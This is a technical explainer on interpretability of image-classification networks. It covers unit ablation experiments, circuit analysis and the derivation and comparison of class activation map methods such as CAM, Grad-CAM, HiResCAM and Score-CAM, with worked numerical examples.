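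For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. But with 365 classes, some class will show a sizeable drop by chance, which inflates the largest drop. Zhou and colleagues checked for this by repeating the experiment with random mixtures of units. They rotated the layer, set one mixture to zero and rotated the layer back. The most affected class lost less accuracy than when they removed a single unit, so the concentration of damage on a few classes is a real property of units.

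They could then reconcile the two sets of results. Removing a more selective unit hurt overall accuracy less but hurt the worst-hit class more. How well a unit matched a concept in Network Dissection also predicted the damage to the worst-hit class, though less strongly, presumably because one object is evidence for several kinds of scene. Using only a unit's concept scores, a simple classifier could pick out the worst-hit class from 365 classes for 38.7% of the units in two networks it had not seen, which is far above chance.

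Removing several units did more damage than removing one. For each class, the researchers removed units one after another, each time picking the one whose removal lowered accuracy on that class most. Removing five units lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made almost no difference.

How much a class depends on one unit also varies with the training procedure. When Zhou and colleagues randomly switched off half the units of the last convolutional layer during training, information about each class spread across the layer. Removing any single unit then reduced accuracy only slightly for any class, and far fewer units matched a concept. The network's overall accuracy was 2 points lower.

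### Training networks to be less selective

An ablated network has learned its task with the unit in place, so the damage says nothing about whether it needed to learn such a unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing what training rewards. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make a classification loss as small as possible. They added a second term:

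training loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity index

A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. The term applied to the convolutional layers but not the output layer, where units have to be selective.

In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty on selectivity (α = −1) cut mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty cut selectivity to 0.12, and accuracy was no different from the ordinary network's. A ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 could lose three fifths of its selectivity without losing accuracy, and about 95% of it with a drop in accuracy of around 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% in the ResNet18 at the highest setting.

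A network could satisfy the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units into mixtures of them. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the most selective mixtures, and found that these also became less selective as the penalty grew. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the best mixtures stayed about as selective as before. A class activation map is a mixture of units from such a layer, so it could still be specific to one class in a network with few selective units.

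*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from these experiments that class selectivity in single units may be a "red herring". That goes too far for emergent object detectors. The penalty acts on selectivity for the labelled classes, and units that detect wheels or fur have little of that selectivity to begin with, because many classes share those features. The experiments also compare networks trained with different objectives. They show that a network can work without class-selective units, but ordinary networks may still use the ones they have.

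The importance of selective units also varies with depth. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, removed growing numbers of units from ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, starting with the most selective. This did less damage than removing units at random in the early and middle layers, but more in the last group of layers. The 2018 study found no such relationship in late layers, though it removed units one at a time for that test, and removing one unit may have no visible effect if others carry the same information.

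Ranadive and colleagues also suggest that selective units in the earlier layers, which the trained network hardly needs, may be left over from a brief period when it depended on them. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first pass through the training pictures, then fell back in the early and middle layers. Strongly penalizing selectivity in those layers from the start left the network permanently worse, but the same penalty did almost no harm if it began after the first pass.

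### The ski-resort experiment

The clearest ablation results come from the VGG-16 scene network in which Bau and colleagues found the airplane unit. For each of the 365 scene classes, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt the network's recognition of that class. They ranked the units on training pictures and measured the effects on other pictures, so that units ranked high by chance would not inflate the results.

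The four units most important for recognizing ski resorts were those Network Dissection had matched to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows accuracy after the researchers removed units in groups. Ski-resort accuracy is balanced accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes, so guessing gives 50%, compared with 0.27% on the 365-way task.

| Units left in the layer | Ski-resort accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
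|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Balanced accuracy makes the first drop look smaller than it is. Removing four units lowered the network's informedness (the hit rate minus the false-positive rate) from 0.63 to 0.28, and removing twenty lowered it to 0.07. With only those twenty units, the network still reached 0.55.

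The results for ski resorts are typical of the 365 scene classes. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units left a balanced accuracy of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 units instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. A small group of units in this layer is therefore both necessary and nearly sufficient for telling one scene from the rest.

The researchers chose the twenty units for their importance, so some of them may not detect objects. However, units that ranked among the top four for many classes matched their concepts more closely than units that were important for one class or none. This would make sense if detecting trees helps the network recognize parks, forests and ski resorts.

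Adversarial attacks provide further evidence. They change a picture too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify it. Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort until the network classified it as a bedroom. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while those for beds, heads and sofas became more active in places where the photograph showed none of these things. Across 1,000 attacked pictures, the units whose activations changed most were those that ablation had shown to be important for the original class or the false one. A heatmap for "bedroom" could show such activity faithfully and still highlight a snowy slope.

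### Removing trees from generated pictures

In an image generator, a unit's effect is visible in the generated picture. Bau and colleagues took a generator trained on photographs of churches and removed the 20 units in one layer that best matched trees. Over 10,000 generated pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The pictures looked as realistic as before and the churches stayed the same, except that walls and windows now appeared where trees had hidden them. The generator had evidently computed parts of the building that the original pictures did not show.

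The researchers also switched units on. They set 20 door units to high values at one position and checked whether a door appeared there. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially in place of a window, and their size and style suited the building. The same settings produced almost no doors in the sky or in trees. The effect of a unit therefore depends on the activations of other units.

Even when a unit matches an object well, other units may also produce that object. In a generator of kitchen pictures, one window unit's activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window. But many pictures with large windows appeared while this unit was inactive, so other units must also be able to produce windows. Similarly, the church generator still drew nearly half the usual area of trees after its 20 best tree units were removed.

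These experiments are good evidence that units can cause what they correlate with. The results apply to classifiers only by analogy, because a generator's units are not detectors.

### What ablation leaves open

Setting a unit to zero can put the network into a state that never occurred in training. In a photograph of a bedroom, for example, the bed unit would be at zero while units for pillows, blankets and headboards stayed active. Later layers were not trained on that combination, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the unfamiliar state rather than the missing information. Unfamiliarity cannot be the main explanation in the ski-resort experiment, because removing 492 units must create a much stranger state than removing 20, yet it did far less harm to the recognition of ski resorts.

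A unit's measured importance also depends on the value that replaces its activation. Morcos and colleagues compared setting units to zero with setting them to their average activation, and in their CIFAR-10 networks, using the average hurt performance more. Zero is a normal value for a unit that is inactive for most images, while setting it to its average makes it weakly active for every image.

Redundancy causes errors in the opposite direction. If a network has two bed units and recognises a bedroom when either is active, removing one changes nothing. Both would appear useless when tested singly, although removing both would badly impair bedroom recognition. Rankings based on single removals, like the one for ski resorts, can miss such pairs.

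Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, proposed that selective units seem dispensable because other units can substitute for them. For each unit, they generated an image meant to activate it strongly and the rest of its layer weakly. They counted how many other units responded to the image more strongly than that unit did. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, the more selective units had more of these potential substitutes, especially in the early layers. A VGG16 trained on ImageNet showed no such pattern, so the explanation may not hold for larger networks. The count also compares raw activations, so it may include some units only because their outputs are generally larger.

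Finally, ablation removes a whole activation map at once. It can show that the bed unit matters for recognizing bedrooms, but not whether the values over the bed or those over the curtains were responsible, which is what a heatmap is meant to show.

### How a car detector is built

The weights leading into a unit are a different kind of evidence, because they show how the network computes the unit's activation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) read these weights by hand in InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet). They call a set of units and the weights connecting them a *circuit*.

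The weights connecting a unit in one layer to a unit in the next form a small grid, for example five by five. The grid shows where the earlier unit's activity raises or lowers the later unit's output.

One unit in the later half of InceptionV1 detects cars, and the network assembles it from units for windows, car bodies and wheels. The window unit has positive weights at the top of the grid and the wheel unit has them at the bottom. A version with only two rows, and without the car body, shows how this works:

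car = windows at top − windows at bottom + wheels at bottom − wheels at top

An upright car gives 1 − 0 + 1 − 0 = 2. An upside-down car gives −2, which the network replaces with zero. A row of windows with no wheels below it gives 1. The unit thus responds to parts in a particular arrangement, which the photographs that activate it most could suggest but not establish. However, the weights do not show that the unit detects cars specifically, because in the simplified version a bus would score as high as a car.

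The next layer has no comparable car unit. The network spreads the car signal over several units that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues interpreted this as superposition, an explanation that Cammarata, who co-wrote the essay, has since rejected. Whatever the reason, the spreading is a problem for anyone who names units by their strongest responses, because a unit named "dog" may carry part of the evidence for a car. A heatmap for a car class may therefore rightly include that unit's activation map.

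A circuit for dogs' heads is more elaborate. Over several layers, the network keeps separate units for heads facing left and heads facing right, and each set inhibits the other. A later unit combines them and responds to a head facing either way. Some units in between respond to a head joined to a neck, with weights that favour a head on the correct side of the neck. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced something so orderly, because the network could have learned to respond to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

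Their evidence is strongest for a simpler case, curve detectors. The weights from an early curve unit to a later one trace the shape of the curve, with positive values along it and small or negative values around it. To test their account of how a curve detector works, the researchers used it to set all of the detector's weights by hand. The hand-set detector behaved much like the original. They had not yet run a similar test on the dog-head circuit, but planned to check it by editing its weights.

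They describe their general claims as speculative. They picked a handful of examples from one network, and even the curve units have many small incoming weights whose role they could not explain. Their grids also simplify the network slightly, because they multiply two successive filters together and ignore the ReLU between them. Finally, the description of a circuit depends on labeling its units correctly. If the "wheel" unit also responds to plates, the interpretation of the car unit is wrong to the same extent.

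### Circuit studies from 2025 and 2026

Reading weights by hand takes too long for a large network, as *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) notes, so researchers have turned to automatic searches. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) observes that researchers studying vision networks have mostly looked for the units or features in a circuit, while those studying language models also identify the connections between components. Many recent vision circuits are therefore lists of important units, closer to the ski-resort experiment than to the car detector.

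*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) analyzes InceptionV1 using features found by a sparse autoencoder instead of the network's own units. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a larger set of patterns, only a few of which are active at once. The paper gives examples of features spread across layers, and says that an overall account of the network is still missing. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) identifies units that respond to an object at different sizes. Removing them harmed recognition of resized objects more than removing random units did.

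Unlike hand-reading, automatic searches start from a set of example pictures, and changing a few of those pictures can yield a different circuit. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) addressed this weakness by running a search 1,000 times, each time leaving out a random 60% or so of the examples, and keeping only the units selected in more than 95% of the runs. With high confidence, adding, removing or replacing any one picture will not change whether those units are kept.

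For "digital watch", the stable units responded to watch faces and dials. Units that the search selected only sometimes responded mostly to hands and wrists, which often appear with a watch but are not part of it. This is some of the best evidence that ordinary training on ImageNet produces units that respond to context, and that a circuit or heatmap can include them without anyone noticing.

The accuracy figures in the same study need careful interpretation because each circuit was tested only on pictures of its own class. In a ResNet-101, the stable circuits kept about a third of the units and classified 95% of pictures correctly, compared with 83% for the ordinary search and 78% for the complete network. But a network that labeled every picture "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles, and removing the units that support other classes biases a network toward the class being tested. The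 balanced accuracy that Bau and colleagues used avoids this problem because it also counts false alarms.

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) used each unit's activation, and the sensitivity of the top class's score to that activation, to estimate how much the unit contributed to the score in a ResNet-50. They then looked for groups of units that tended to contribute together. Removing 2% of a layer's units, chosen from the two groups most closely tied to the black widow spider class, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across classes, fewer units had to be removed to stop the network from recognizing a class when they were chosen by their contributions than when they were chosen by their activations.

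Contributions can be negative, unlike activations after ReLU. Melander and colleagues found that a highly active unit may lower a class's score, as a stove unit would for "bedroom".

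## How activation maps are combined into an explanation

A method needs a weight for each unit so that it can, for example, subtract the right amount of the stove unit's map from a heatmap for "bedroom". CAM takes these weights from the network itself, which requires the network's final layers to have a particular structure.

Zhou and colleagues based the method on the 2014 finding that units learn to locate objects without being trained on object locations. They noted that a network loses this ability when it uses fully connected layers for classification. They therefore removed those layers from AlexNet and VGG, and some of the last layers from GoogLeNet, and replaced them with a convolutional layer of 1,024 units. This is followed by *global average pooling*, which replaces each activation map with its average. A single final layer then computes each class score as a weighted sum of the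 1,024 averages.

The change raised error rates on ImageNet's validation images from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG, from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet, and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Adding two convolutional layers to AlexNet brought its error rate back down to 44.9%. A CAM made this way explains the altered network, whose last 1,024 units are new. ResNet and DenseNet already end in pooling and one final layer, so CAM applies to them without changes.

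### Splitting the class score over the grid

Let *f*ₖ(*p*) be the activation of unit *k* at position *p* of the grid, and *w*ₖ the weight that connects the unit to one class. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling step as a sum instead of an average, which changes only the scale, and set the constant that a final layer usually adds to zero. The class score *S* is then

*S* = Σₖ *w*ₖ Σₚ *f*ₖ(*p*)

The order of addition makes no difference, so one can add over the units first and over the positions afterwards:

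*S* = Σₚ *M*(*p*), where *M*(*p*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ *f*ₖ(*p*)

*M* is the class activation map. Its values over all positions add up to the class score.

Suppose the grid has two rows and two columns and the last layer has two units, one for wheels and one for trees. For the class "car", the wheel unit has a weight of 2 and the tree unit has a weight of −1.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
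|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel unit | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree unit | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Map for "car" | −3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The network computes the score without computing the map. It adds up each unit's activations, which gives 4 and 3, and then computes 2 × 4 − 1 × 3 = 5. The map's values also add up to 5, but they show that the top right raised the score by 8 and the top left lowered it by 3. When Zhou and colleagues compared the maps of several classes for a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part, and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

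The derivation requires pooling that sums or averages each activation map. Some earlier work used the maximum of each map instead, so only one position per unit affected the score. Zhou and colleagues argue that averaging also trains a network to respond to the whole of an object, because every low value reduces the average, while with the maximum it is enough to respond to one distinctive part. GoogLeNet classified about equally well with either kind of pooling.

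CAM accounts exactly for the class score, but a prediction depends on how that score compares with the other classes' scores. Suppose someone adds 2 to the tree unit's weight for every class. In any picture, this raises all the class scores by the same amount (6 in this one), so the network's probabilities never change. But the tree unit's weight for "car" goes from −1 to 1, and the top left of the map goes from −3 to 3. CAM can therefore show a tree as evidence against a car in one network and as evidence for a car in another, even though the two networks make identical predictions.

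Subtracting one class's map from another's removes the disagreement, because the added amount cancels. Finer-CAM, a method in the review by Eshghi and colleagues, makes this kind of comparison to explain why a class scored higher than a similar one.

### Replacing the weights with gradients

In an ordinary VGG network, several fully connected layers stand between the last activation maps and the class score, so no single weight connects a unit to a class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the missing weight with a gradient. The gradient of the class score at one position is the rate at which the score changes when the unit's activation there changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network yields the gradients for every unit and position. Grad-CAM averages them over the *Z* positions of each map:

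αₖ = (1 ÷ *Z*) Σₚ ∂*S* ÷ ∂*f*ₖ(*p*)

Grad-CAM(*p*) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ *f*ₖ(*p*))

The method needs no retraining or change to the network. It also works for outputs other than a class, such as a word in a caption or an answer to a question about the picture.

In a network that ends in global average pooling and one final layer, Grad-CAM reduces to CAM. The class score is *S* = Σₖ *w*ₖ × (1 ÷ *Z*) Σₚ *f*ₖ(*p*), so raising one activation of unit *k* changes the score by *w*ₖ ÷ *Z* times the increase. This gradient is the same at every position, so its average is also *w*ₖ ÷ *Z*. Before clipping, the Grad-CAM map is therefore the CAM map divided by *Z*. The division has no visible effect because programs rescale the map before displaying it. In the car example, *Z* is 4, so the map becomes −0.75, 2, 0 and 0, and clipping leaves 0, 2, 0 and 0.

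Selvaraju and colleagues clip the negative values because they probably belong to other classes, and because boxes drawn from unclipped maps fitted the objects much worse. But a reader of the clipped map can't see that the tree counted against "car", and the remaining values add up to more than the score of 1.25 in this example.

When more layers follow the last activation maps, the gradient is only a local approximation. Suppose later layers cap the evidence from a bed unit, so that the score is 5 whenever the unit's activation is 5 or more. If the activation is 8, a small change in it doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero and the bed doesn't appear in the heatmap. Yet removing the bed unit would lower the score from 5 to 0. Eshghi and colleagues count this among the main weaknesses of gradient methods, which measure the score's sensitivity to a unit rather than the unit's contribution.

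Programs that carry the name Grad-CAM also differ in what they differentiate. The original uses the class score, but Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found implementations that use the probability instead, which is easier to obtain from someone else's model. For a network with pooling, the weight of unit *k* is then proportional to

*w*ₖ − (the average of unit *k*'s weights for all classes, each weighted by that class's probability)

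This version compares the class with the others, so adding the same amount to every class's weight no longer changes the map. When the network is nearly certain of "bedroom", the comparison is mostly with the closest competitor. This heatmap measures something different from the original, and readers can seldom tell from a published figure which of the two it shows.

### When the classifier treats positions differently

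Grad-CAM averages each unit's gradients over all positions, which does no harm when the gradients are the same everywhere. But some networks feed the last activation maps into a single fully connected layer without pooling. That layer has a separate weight for each unit at each position, so the gradients can differ between positions. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) showed that Grad-CAM can highlight places that did not support the class in these networks.

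For example, suppose one unit has activations of 2 and 1 at two positions, and the classifier's weights for those positions are −1 and 5.

score = −1 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 3

The first position lowers the score by 2 and the second raises it by 5. The gradients are the weights, −1 and 5, which average 2. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by 2, giving 4 and 2, so it highlights the first position most strongly even though that position lowered the score.

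HiResCAM, the method that Draelos and Carin propose, multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position before adding over the units:

HiResCAM(*p*) = Σₖ (∂*S* ÷ ∂*f*ₖ(*p*)) × *f*ₖ(*p*)

In the example, HiResCAM gives −2 and 5, which add up to the score of 3. In any network of this type, the score is the sum of weight times activation over all units and positions, plus a constant, so the gradient at each position equals the weight there. HiResCAM therefore adds up exactly the same terms at each position as the network does.

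Grad-CAM would get this example wrong whatever single weight it gave the unit. With only one unit, the heatmap is always proportional to the activation map, so the first position gets twice the value of the second. A variant called XGrad-CAM has the same problem. It counts gradients more heavily at positions where the unit is more active, which here gives a weight of (2 ÷ 3) × (−1) + (1 ÷ 3) × 5 = 1, apart from a constant factor. The resulting map has values 2 and 1, which add up to the correct score but divide it wrongly between the two positions.

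The error doesn't matter for networks that end in pooling and one final layer, such as ResNet, because CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map at the last convolutional layer. If several fully connected layers follow, as in VGG and AlexNet, their maps differ, and Draelos and Carin note that neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM has a guarantee. The bed unit with the capped score shows why HiResCAM has none. The unit's gradient is zero, so HiResCAM also leaves the bed out.

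Draelos and Carin trained versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without pooling on photographs of 20 kinds of object. They report that HiResCAM's distance from the locations the model used was zero in every case, but this was guaranteed because they used the same formula to compute those locations. In a more informative test, paid workers compared 250 pairs of maps without knowing which method had made each one. For 18 of the 20 kinds of object, the workers chose Grad-CAM's highlight as more focused on the object more often than HiResCAM's, so the less faithful map often seemed more plausible.

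They also applied both methods to a network that finds abnormalities in chest scans. For two lung conditions, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM map might have rejected the network in the mistaken belief that it relied on areas outside the lungs.

### Other ways to set the weights

Most later methods keep the weighted sum and change the weights. An early example, *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017), describes a hypothetical grid of 80 positions and three units that respond to three instances of the same object. The units are active at 15, 4 and 2 positions, and the gradient is 1 wherever a unit is active and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM gives them weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest instance almost disappears. To make all three show equally, Grad-CAM++ drops the negative gradients,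 multiplies each remaining one by its own coefficient and adds them up, which still yields one weight per unit.

The formula they derived for the coefficients does not do this in practice. In most implementations it amounts to

coefficient at *p* = 1 ÷ (2 + gradient at *p* × sum of the unit's activations)

Lerma and Lucas computed the coefficients in a VGG16 for 10,000 pictures and found that the second term in the denominator is usually tiny, so nearly all the coefficients are close to 1/2. Multiplying every gradient by the same number doesn't visibly change the heatmap, and the three units would keep their ratio of 15 to 4 to 2. Grad-CAM++ is therefore practically Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed, and that simpler method gives almost the same heatmaps.

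The derivation also contains errors. It uses a single equation per class to solve for many coefficients, and it treats them as constants although they depend on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving α*x* = *x*² by differentiating both sides and concluding that α = 2*x*. When the denominator is near zero, the coefficient becomes very large in magnitude, and the most extreme value across the 10,000 pictures was about −1.4 million.

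Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM avoid gradients by running the network again for each unit. This makes them slow, because VGG-16 has 512 units in its last convolutional layer and ResNet-50 has 2,048.

In *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) enlarge a unit's activation map to the size of the picture, rescale it to run from 0 to 1 and multiply the picture by it, so that what the unit responds to stays visible and the rest goes dark. They pass the masked picture through the network, record the class score, and repeat this for every unit. A softmax, the function that also turns class scores into probabilities, then converts the results into positive weights that add up to 1. Without the softmax, the map for "cat" in a picture of a cat and a dog covered the dog as well.

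Wang and colleagues justify the extra work with an example in which Grad-CAM gave three maps weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. When they showed the network only the region under each map, the map with the largest weight raised the score least. The example shows that the two measures can disagree, but not which is right. A picture that is dark except for a dog's head is unlike the training images, so part of the change in score may be due to the unusual input. Ablation has the same problem. Another problem is that rescaling gives a unit that barely responds a mask as bright as that of a unit that responds strongly.

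Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, turn the ablation experiment into a heatmap. They set one unit's activation map to zero and measure how far the class score falls, for the one picture they want to explain. The usual formula for the weight is

weight = (score − score without the unit) ÷ score

This handles the capped bed unit correctly, because removing the unit lowers the score from 5 to 0, which gives a weight of 1. In a network with pooling, however, it does not reduce to CAM. Removing a unit there lowers the score by the classifier's weight times the unit's total activation, so the activation counts twice, once in the unit's weight and again in its map. In the example with the car, removing the wheel unit lowers the score by 8 and removing the tree unit raises it by 3. The weights are 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 and −3 ÷ 5 = −0.6, and the map has −1.8 at the top left and 6.4 at the top right,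 compared with CAM's −3 and 8. Relative to the tree, the wheel therefore counts for more in this map than in the score.

*LayerCAM* obtains finer detail from earlier layers. Earlier layers have larger grids, but their gradients vary so much across positions that an average over the whole map means little. As Eshghi and colleagues describe it, LayerCAM uses the positive gradient at each position. It is therefore HiResCAM with the negative gradients set to zero, and in the example with two positions it gives 0 and 5. Selvaraju and colleagues had earlier tried to get finer detail by multiplying the Grad-CAM map by a fine-grained map of influential pixels. The fine-grained map looks nearly the same for every class, so the sharp edges in the product contain little information about the class.

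*Eigen-CAM* (Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) uses no information about the class. It finds the first principal component of the activations, which is roughly the combination of units most active across the grid, and displays its strength at each position. In the car example, this component is the wheel unit alone, so the map is 0, 4, 0 and 0. It would be the same for the class "forest". *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) points out that such a map does not reflect what contributed to the prediction.

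Bany Muhammad and Yeasin see this independence as an advantage. When they altered pictures slightly so that VGG-16 misclassified them, the Grad-CAM maps changed but the Eigen-CAM maps hardly did. They conclude that such attacks affect mainly the fully connected layers. The attack on the ski-resort photograph is evidence against this, since it changed the units for snow and beds in the last convolutional layer. The most prominent pattern in a layer can stay the same while smaller changes elsewhere alter the prediction, and a map that doesn't change with the prediction cannot explain why the prediction changed.

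### The arithmetic works for any weights

A heatmap that accurately highlights a bed depends on three things: the arithmetic of the weighted sum, a correspondence between grid positions and places in the picture, and activations that track something people can name. Only the arithmetic has a proof, which assumes nothing about the network beyond the structure of its final layers. The values of a class activation map add up exactly to the class score even if every weight in the network is random.

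An untrained network can produce a plausible Grad-CAM map. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) analysed a small network with random weights, consisting of one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one final layer. They proved that if the convolutional layer has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at each position has a lower bound that increases with the brightness of the image patch beneath it. The random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the sum at each position averages zero before clipping. Clipping sets the negative sums to zero, which makes the average positive. For a photograph of a white dog on dark grass, the untrained network's map would tend to highlight the dog.

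The theorem also covers positions that the final layer does not use. Taimeskhanov and colleagues then tested trained networks with part of the grid masked.

### From a grid position to a place in the picture

Each heatmap value belongs to a grid position, but a reader sees it over a region of the photograph. The match between the two depends on the unit's effective receptive field, the part of its theoretical receptive field that substantially influences its activation. Luo and colleagues measured a pixel's influence by the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to that pixel, and worked out how this influence spreads through a stack of layers.

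The simplest case is a single row of pixels and filters that add up two neighbouring values. After four layers, one output depends on five pixels. The number of paths from each pixel to the output is

1, 4, 6, 4, 1

so the central pixel has six times the influence of the pixels at the ends. In two dimensions the numbers multiply, and the centre has 36 times the influence of a corner. As layers accumulate, the pattern approaches the bell curve of a normal distribution.

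For *n* layers of filters *k* pixels wide, with equal weights and steps of one pixel, the standard deviation of this curve is

√(*n*(*k*² − 1) ÷ 12)

The effective field thus grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows linearly. With twenty layers of three-pixel-wide filters, the theoretical field is 41 pixels across. The influence along one direction has a standard deviation of about 3.7 pixels, so about 95% of it comes from the middle 15 pixels.

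The formula assumes equal weights and no ReLU, so real networks follow it only approximately. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, the field grew with the number of layers raised to the power 0.56 instead of 0.5. Filters that move several pixels at a time widen the field considerably, and so does training. In a ResNet trained to label street scenes, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, while the effective field was about 100 pixels before training and about 150 afterwards. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) describes how to measure the effective field in a trained network by sending a gradient back from a single grid position to the pixels and adding up the results over many pictures. Because the result is an average, the influence may be distributed quite differently in any one picture.

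Neighbouring positions in that ResNet lie 16 pixels apart, so the effective field of one position spans about nine of them. Enlarging the grid to the size of the picture does not account for this overlap. Taimeskhanov and colleagues built a network based on VGG whose classifier does not use the bottom nine of the grid's 14 rows. The receptive fields of the other rows extend into the lower part of the picture, so only the bottom 24% has no influence on the score. HiResCAM correctly gives the nine rows a value of zero, but after enlargement the zeros cover 61% of the picture. More than a third of the picture can thus affect the prediction and still appear blank. The guarantee that HiResCAM highlights only what the network used applies to positions in the grid, not to pixels.

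Training does little to keep activations at the positions of the image features that caused them, because the classification task doesn't directly reward it. Global average pooling combines all the positions in a map, so rearranging them doesn't change the score. Suppose an extra layer moved every activation map one position to the right and wrapped the last column round to the first. The network would classify every picture exactly as before, but in a typical design each heatmap would sit 32 pixels too far to the right. Heatmaps line up with photographs as well as they do mainly because of how convolution works.

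### Rotating the units

Finally, the units must respond to something recognizable, which Zhou and colleagues assumed based on the earlier studies. If the units responded to nothing in particular, the map would still add up to the score, but a reader could not tell what the highlighted region contributed.

It seems to follow that the units must be object detectors. For CAM this is not so, since its maps survive the rotation that removed most of the matched concepts from AlexNet's units, and the same holds for Grad-CAM. Let **a**(*p*) be the list of all the units' activations at position *p*, and **w** the list of the classifier's weights for a class. Then *M*(*p*) = **w** · **a**(*p*), where the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up. A rotation *R* of both lists leaves such products unchanged:

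(*R***w**) · (*R***a**(*p*)) = **w** · **a**(*p*)

so the class activation map is the same at every position.

For Grad-CAM, suppose the later layers undo the rotation, so the network computes the same score as before. Let **g** be the list of gradients at one position. A small change **d** in the activations changes the score by **g** · **d**. After the rotation, the same change becomes *R***d** and must have the same effect on the score. This holds for every **d** only if the new gradients are *R***g**. The average of the rotated gradients is the rotated average, so the weighted sum is again unchanged. The clipped map is also unchanged, because clipping comes after the sum. The same argument holds for HiResCAM at each position.

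The example with the car confirms it. A rotation by 45 degrees turns the wheel and tree units into two mixtures:

first mixture = (wheel + tree) ÷ √2

second mixture = (tree − wheel) ÷ √2

The classifier's weights change from 2 and −1 to 1 ÷ √2 and −3 ÷ √2. At the top left, where the tree unit's activation was 3, both mixtures equal 3 ÷ √2, and the map's value is 3 ÷ 2 − 9 ÷ 2 = −3. At the top right, the mixtures are 4 ÷ √2 and −4 ÷ √2, and the map's value is 4 ÷ 2 + 12 ÷ 2 = 8. The map is the same as the one from the two detectors, even though neither mixture detects wheels or trees.

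CAM and Grad-CAM can therefore highlight a bed without a unit that detects beds, as long as the activations at the bed's position, taken together, differ from those elsewhere in a way that a weighted sum can pick up. The number of object detectors in a network is thus no evidence about how far to trust a CAM or Grad-CAM heatmap, even though the detectors inspired the method.

Methods that treat the units one at a time do depend on the choice of units. With Ablation-CAM, removing the first mixture lowers the score from 5 to 1.5 and removing the second lowers it to 3.5, so their weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The map is then about 2.1 at the top left and 1.1 at the top right, compared with −1.8 and 6.4 for the original units. The network computes the same scores in both cases, but the map's evidence for "car" has moved from the wheel to the tree.

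| Method | How it weights an activation map | Does rotating the units leave the heatmap unchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | The classifier's weight for the unit | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | Yes |
| HiResCAM | Gradient at each position | Yes |
| Eigen-CAM | The unit's share in the first principal component | Yes |
| Grad-CAM++ | Sum of positive gradients, each with a coefficient | No |
| LayerCAM | Positive gradient at each position | No |
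| Ablation-CAM | Relative fall in the score without the unit | No |
| Score-CAM | Score for the picture masked by the unit's map | No |

Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM depend on the individual units because they discard negative gradients before adding up the maps, and rotation changes which gradients are negative. Score-CAM depends on the units most directly, since it masks the image with each unit's map and runs the network on the result. The mask from a good bed unit leaves the bed visible. The second mixture, rescaled to the range 0 to 1, would leave the tree fully visible, hide the wheel and show the two empty corners at 57% brightness.

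This dependence is not necessarily a fault. Because of ReLU, individual units are more natural parts of a network than arbitrary mixtures of them, so it is sensible to test what happens when one is removed. The test works poorly when two bed units can substitute for each other. Removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so Ablation-CAM gives both a weight of zero and the bed disappears from the heatmap. If a rotation had combined two equally active bed units into a single mixture, removing that mixture would lower the score, and the bed would reappear.

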